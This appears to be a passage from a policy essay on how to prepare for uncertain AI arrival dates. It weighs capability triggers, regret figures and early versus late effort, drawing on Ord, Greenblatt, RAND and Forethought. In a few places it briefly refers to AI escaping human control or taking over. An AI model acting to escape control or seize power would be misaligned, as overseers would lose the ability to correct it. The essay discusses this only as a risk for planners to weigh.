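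Some measures help if AI arrives early but do harm if it arrives late. Ord's example is the American restriction on exporting advanced chips to China. It slows Chinese AI companies for a few years, but it also gives China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 China would have had 13 years to get good at making chips. According to Ord, White House officials considered this while drafting the controls but were focused on earlier dates. Someone with a wide probability distribution has to weigh this later harm, which someone who expects AI in 2028 can ignore.

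A more philosophical objection is that if the stakes are large enough, a small probability can justify anything. The usual comparison is with Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of infinite reward outweighs every earthly loss. Ord calculates that a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, and almost any project to prevent that many deaths would seem justified.

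Greenblatt replies that people act on small chances all the time. They vote, fight in wars and campaign for policies that might slightly reduce the risk of nuclear war. Few would object to entering a lottery with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning if it paid out more than it cost on average. The late forecaster's 7% is far higher than any of these chances, so the objection is weak against the safeguard. It is stronger when a tiny probability is itself a guess, since nobody can tell one in a million from one in a billion. Even when the stakes are enormous, money and skilled people are limited, so a project has to do more good than the next best use of them. An estimate of "80 million expected deaths" isn't enough to show that it does.

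Finally, it may be better to prepare for shocks in general than for one event. This approach is usually called resilience, and its prominent advocates include the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology that will spread gradually. Better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, for example, are worth having whenever human-level AI arrives, and would help even if it never did. Such defences avoid most of the problems above, because they don't depend on one design of AI and nobody has to stake their credibility on a date.

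The RAND report also favours flexibility and adaptability over fixed investments, although it acknowledges that AGI within one to four years might overtake much of the institutional preparation it describes. Resilience takes time to build too. It is weakest against an AI that escapes human control, the danger that most worries people who expect AGI early, because general defences may not hold against a system more capable than the defenders. General resilience is probably the right priority for someone who thinks that danger is remote, but someone who thinks it likely also needs specific safeguards.

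### Measures that wait for a capability

A measure can be tied to what AI can do instead of to a date. For example, a government might pass a law now that takes effect only when AI reaches a specified level of capability, so that people who disagree about when that will happen can still agree on the law. Someone who expects AI to reach that level late gives up little by accepting the law, since they expect it to stay dormant for a long time.

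The RAND report gives two examples of such triggers: AI that completes software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. If either appears, planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far off. The report also suggests different triggers for different policies. Planners should base safety measures on what AI can do, but they can base worker retraining on changes in the labour market and support innovation without waiting for any signal.

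A trigger has to come early enough to cover the lead time, which is hard. Suppose a measure must be working by the time AI reaches a time horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. If horizons double every four months, a four-year lead time covers 12 doublings, so the trigger must be set at 1/4,096 of that horizon.

| Lead time of the measure | Trigger if horizons double every 4 months | Trigger if horizons double every 7 months |
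|---|---|---|
| 6 months | about 700 hours | about 1,100 hours |
| 2 years | 31 hours | about 190 hours |
| 4 years | 29 minutes | 17 hours |

For a measure that takes six months, the trigger is close to the danger level and hardly depends on the pace of progress. For one that takes four years, the trigger is between half an hour and two working days, levels that AI had passed by November 2026. METR most recently measured about a work-week, which on the faster trend is already above the trigger for a two-year measure. Capability triggers therefore suit quick measures, but waiting for one often means starting a slow measure too late.

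Doing the work in two stages can help. Suppose the first two years of work on the four-year safeguard cost only $20 million, and the remaining two years can wait for a sign that AI is close. If the sign always comes at least two years before AI does, the largest regret from this plan is about $20 million. If AI arrives in 2033 and the sign comes too late, the regret is about $220 million. The plan is better than starting all the work early only if the sign is reliable.

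That trust depends on good measurement. The RAND report says that models often reach the maximum score on a leading benchmark within two years of its release, and that test questions leak into training data. It recommends secret test sets, tests that change every month, and evaluators outside the leading companies. Yearly assessments would also be too slow if progress is fast. For a trigger based on automated AI research, the companies have the best data and commercial reasons not to share it.

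People can interpret even a numerical trigger differently, as Cotra and Anthropic did with the company's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. A good trigger specifies the test, who runs it, the score required and what happens next. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Officials could rehearse their response to a capability trigger in the same way. Another reader suggested asking AI researchers what their own alarm would be, and a third added that they should also say how much warning it would give.

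### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

People who want to prepare have to choose which arrival date to prepare for, since the best preparation for 2028 is rarely the best for 2045. Ord recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. He thinks governments do far too little of this hedging, but he also thinks people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more.

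His example is a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to a real effect on the world. On his curve there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if he were sure to have enough time. He once thought it was too late to write another book and now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. In 2009 he also helped found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. These examples show how much a slow project can achieve when it succeeds, but a fair average would include the organisations that failed and the books nobody read.

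Greenblatt disagrees, arguing that most people should focus on preparing for AI to arrive early. He gives early arrival a high probability, but his case rests as much on how useful the work would be. If AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each person's work matters more. The risk is also higher, and planning is easier because the AI will be more like today's. He adds that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI arrives late, whereas work aimed at late dates is less often useful if it arrives early.

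The disagreement can be reduced to two numbers. Let ordinary short-term work be worth 1 if AI arrives late and *k* if it arrives early. A long project is worth *V* if AI arrives late and nothing if AI arrives before it pays off, which has probability *q*. The long project is then the better choice if

V > 1 + kq/(1 − q)

| Chance that AI arrives first | *V* needed if short-term work is equally useful either way | *V* needed if it is 3 times as useful when AI arrives early |
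|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord) | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% (Greenblatt, for automated AI research) | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 13 |

Ord's view holds only if some long projects do at least about twice as much good as the alternatives. He thinks some do 10 or 100 times as much, which would make them worth starting even with Greenblatt's probabilities. At a 50% chance of arrival within five years, Greenblatt's view holds only if most people have no long project more than about four times as good as what they could do now. Both can be right about different people. Someone who can found a new research field should probably do so, and someone whose best slow option is only slightly better than their best fast one should take the fast one. The probability of early arrival outweighs a large difference in quality only when it is very high. For someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will arrive first, even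 a project ten times as good isn't worth starting if early work is three times as useful.

The figure of 3 comes from a post on the blog *Multiplier* by tlevin (2026), which works through whether to take a two-year master's degree in public policy. The student would do nothing useful in 2027 and 2028, then have 40% more impact each year until 2036. The post weights each period by the share of important decisions about AI that will fall within it, using rough numbers that Greenblatt endorsed: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The degree gains 18 points (40% of the 45 points in 2029–2036) and loses the 15 points before 2029, so it is worth taking.

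The post then adjusts for how much one person can achieve in each period. It multiplies the years before 2029 by 3 and the years after 2036 by a third, which puts 44% of the total before 2029 and makes the degree a clear mistake. But any multiplier above 1.2 for the years before 2029 would be enough to make the degree not worthwhile, since 15 × 1.2 is 18. The decision therefore depends on the multipliers, which tlevin admits may be totally wrong because they come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question.

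There are also good reasons to think effort may achieve more if AI arrives late. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. The effective altruism community, which many people working on AI risk come from, has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued for nine years, the community would be 2.4 to 7.5 times as large by 2035, and it would know more about what to do. Preventing an AI takeover would also be worth more, because MacAskill and Taylor estimate that a future without one would be 30–50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027. The main reason is that a sudden early transition is more likely to leave a few people with most of the power.

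Forethought concludes that which arrival dates a person should prepare for depends on what that person has to offer. Researchers and policy experts who can start at once probably achieve most by reducing the risk of takeover if AI arrives early. Donors may achieve more by preparing for AI that arrives around 2035, because new organisations can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. Work on making the future go well once people have avoided a takeover probably does the most good if AI is more than ten years away. Forethought presents these as rough judgments, and the comparison of values rests on guesses about politics in 2045. Greenblatt finds the point about improving the future after a takeover is avoided the most persuasive argument against his own view, but he doubts that such a large share of the work should go to it.

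### What to do early and what to leave until later

Some work is more valuable when done early, whatever the date, while other work is less valuable. Ord's *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014) gives one reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what it will look like, so early research on a specific danger may address the wrong one, or someone may later be able to do it more easily with better tools. Ord thought such research might have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

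Four other considerations favour an early start. Starting early can reveal that a whole field is heading in the wrong direction before it has gone far. Skills and influence are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner. Growth compounds, and Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to be done in stages, so adding more people at the end can't make up for lost years, though Ord was least sure of this point. He concluded that the following decade should go mainly to strategy, training and growth, with most of the specialised research coming later.

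Ord assumed there was plenty of time when he gave that advice. He relied on Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose dates implied that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. His own median estimate is now 2038, twelve years away, and early forms of the systems that worry people already exist. By his own argument, the balance should have shifted a long way towards specialised research. Recruitment loses the most value, because the benefits of recruiting in 2026 have far less time to compound. Research that has to proceed in stages is now urgent for anyone who expects human-level AI in the 2030s, but largely pointless for someone who is sure it will arrive in 2027.

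Delaney, in *What timelines to act on* (2026), argues that it is easier to switch from early dates to late ones than the reverse, because a late arrival leaves time to make a new plan. Delaney thinks the arguments for early dates are slightly stronger overall and suggests acting as if AI will arrive at the 30% point of one's distribution. That is about 2033 on Ord's curve and early 2029 on Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic. It is convenient for someone who has to pick one date, but it can mislead someone whose best opportunities fall at other dates on the curve.

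The ability to switch plans is also not fully reliable, because a community that has spent three years on emergency measures can't recover three years of training and recruitment. Predicting an early date can do damage too, as a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Ord's essay argued. AI companies have justified building more powerful systems by saying that such AI is coming soon anyway and that a careful company should be in the lead. If AI would otherwise have arrived late, acting on that reasoning helps bring it forward.

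Ord wants governments and the AI safety community to make sure that somebody is preparing for each period in which human-level AI might plausibly arrive, while individuals specialise. Staff at leading AI companies and officials already in key posts can do the most to prepare for its arrival within two years. A school pupil can do almost nothing to prepare for arrival in 2027, but could be a senior official by 2045. Two people with the same probability distribution can therefore reasonably choose to prepare for very different dates.

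A government or large funder can pay for several plans at once, so it has less excuse for betting on one date. Mowshowitz suggests that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than there may be, or if it assumes that the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. A four-year safeguard on its own has the first fault, and an emergency plan for 2027 on its own has the second. Few single projects could avoid both, so this test is best applied to a whole set of projects.

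People disagree about how well effort is now divided. Ord suspects that people working on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival. A commenter on his essay thought the opposite, having seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon. tlevin guesses that the field's division is about right. None of them has a count of the people and money going to work that brings benefits within two, ten or twenty years, and they can't settle the question without one.
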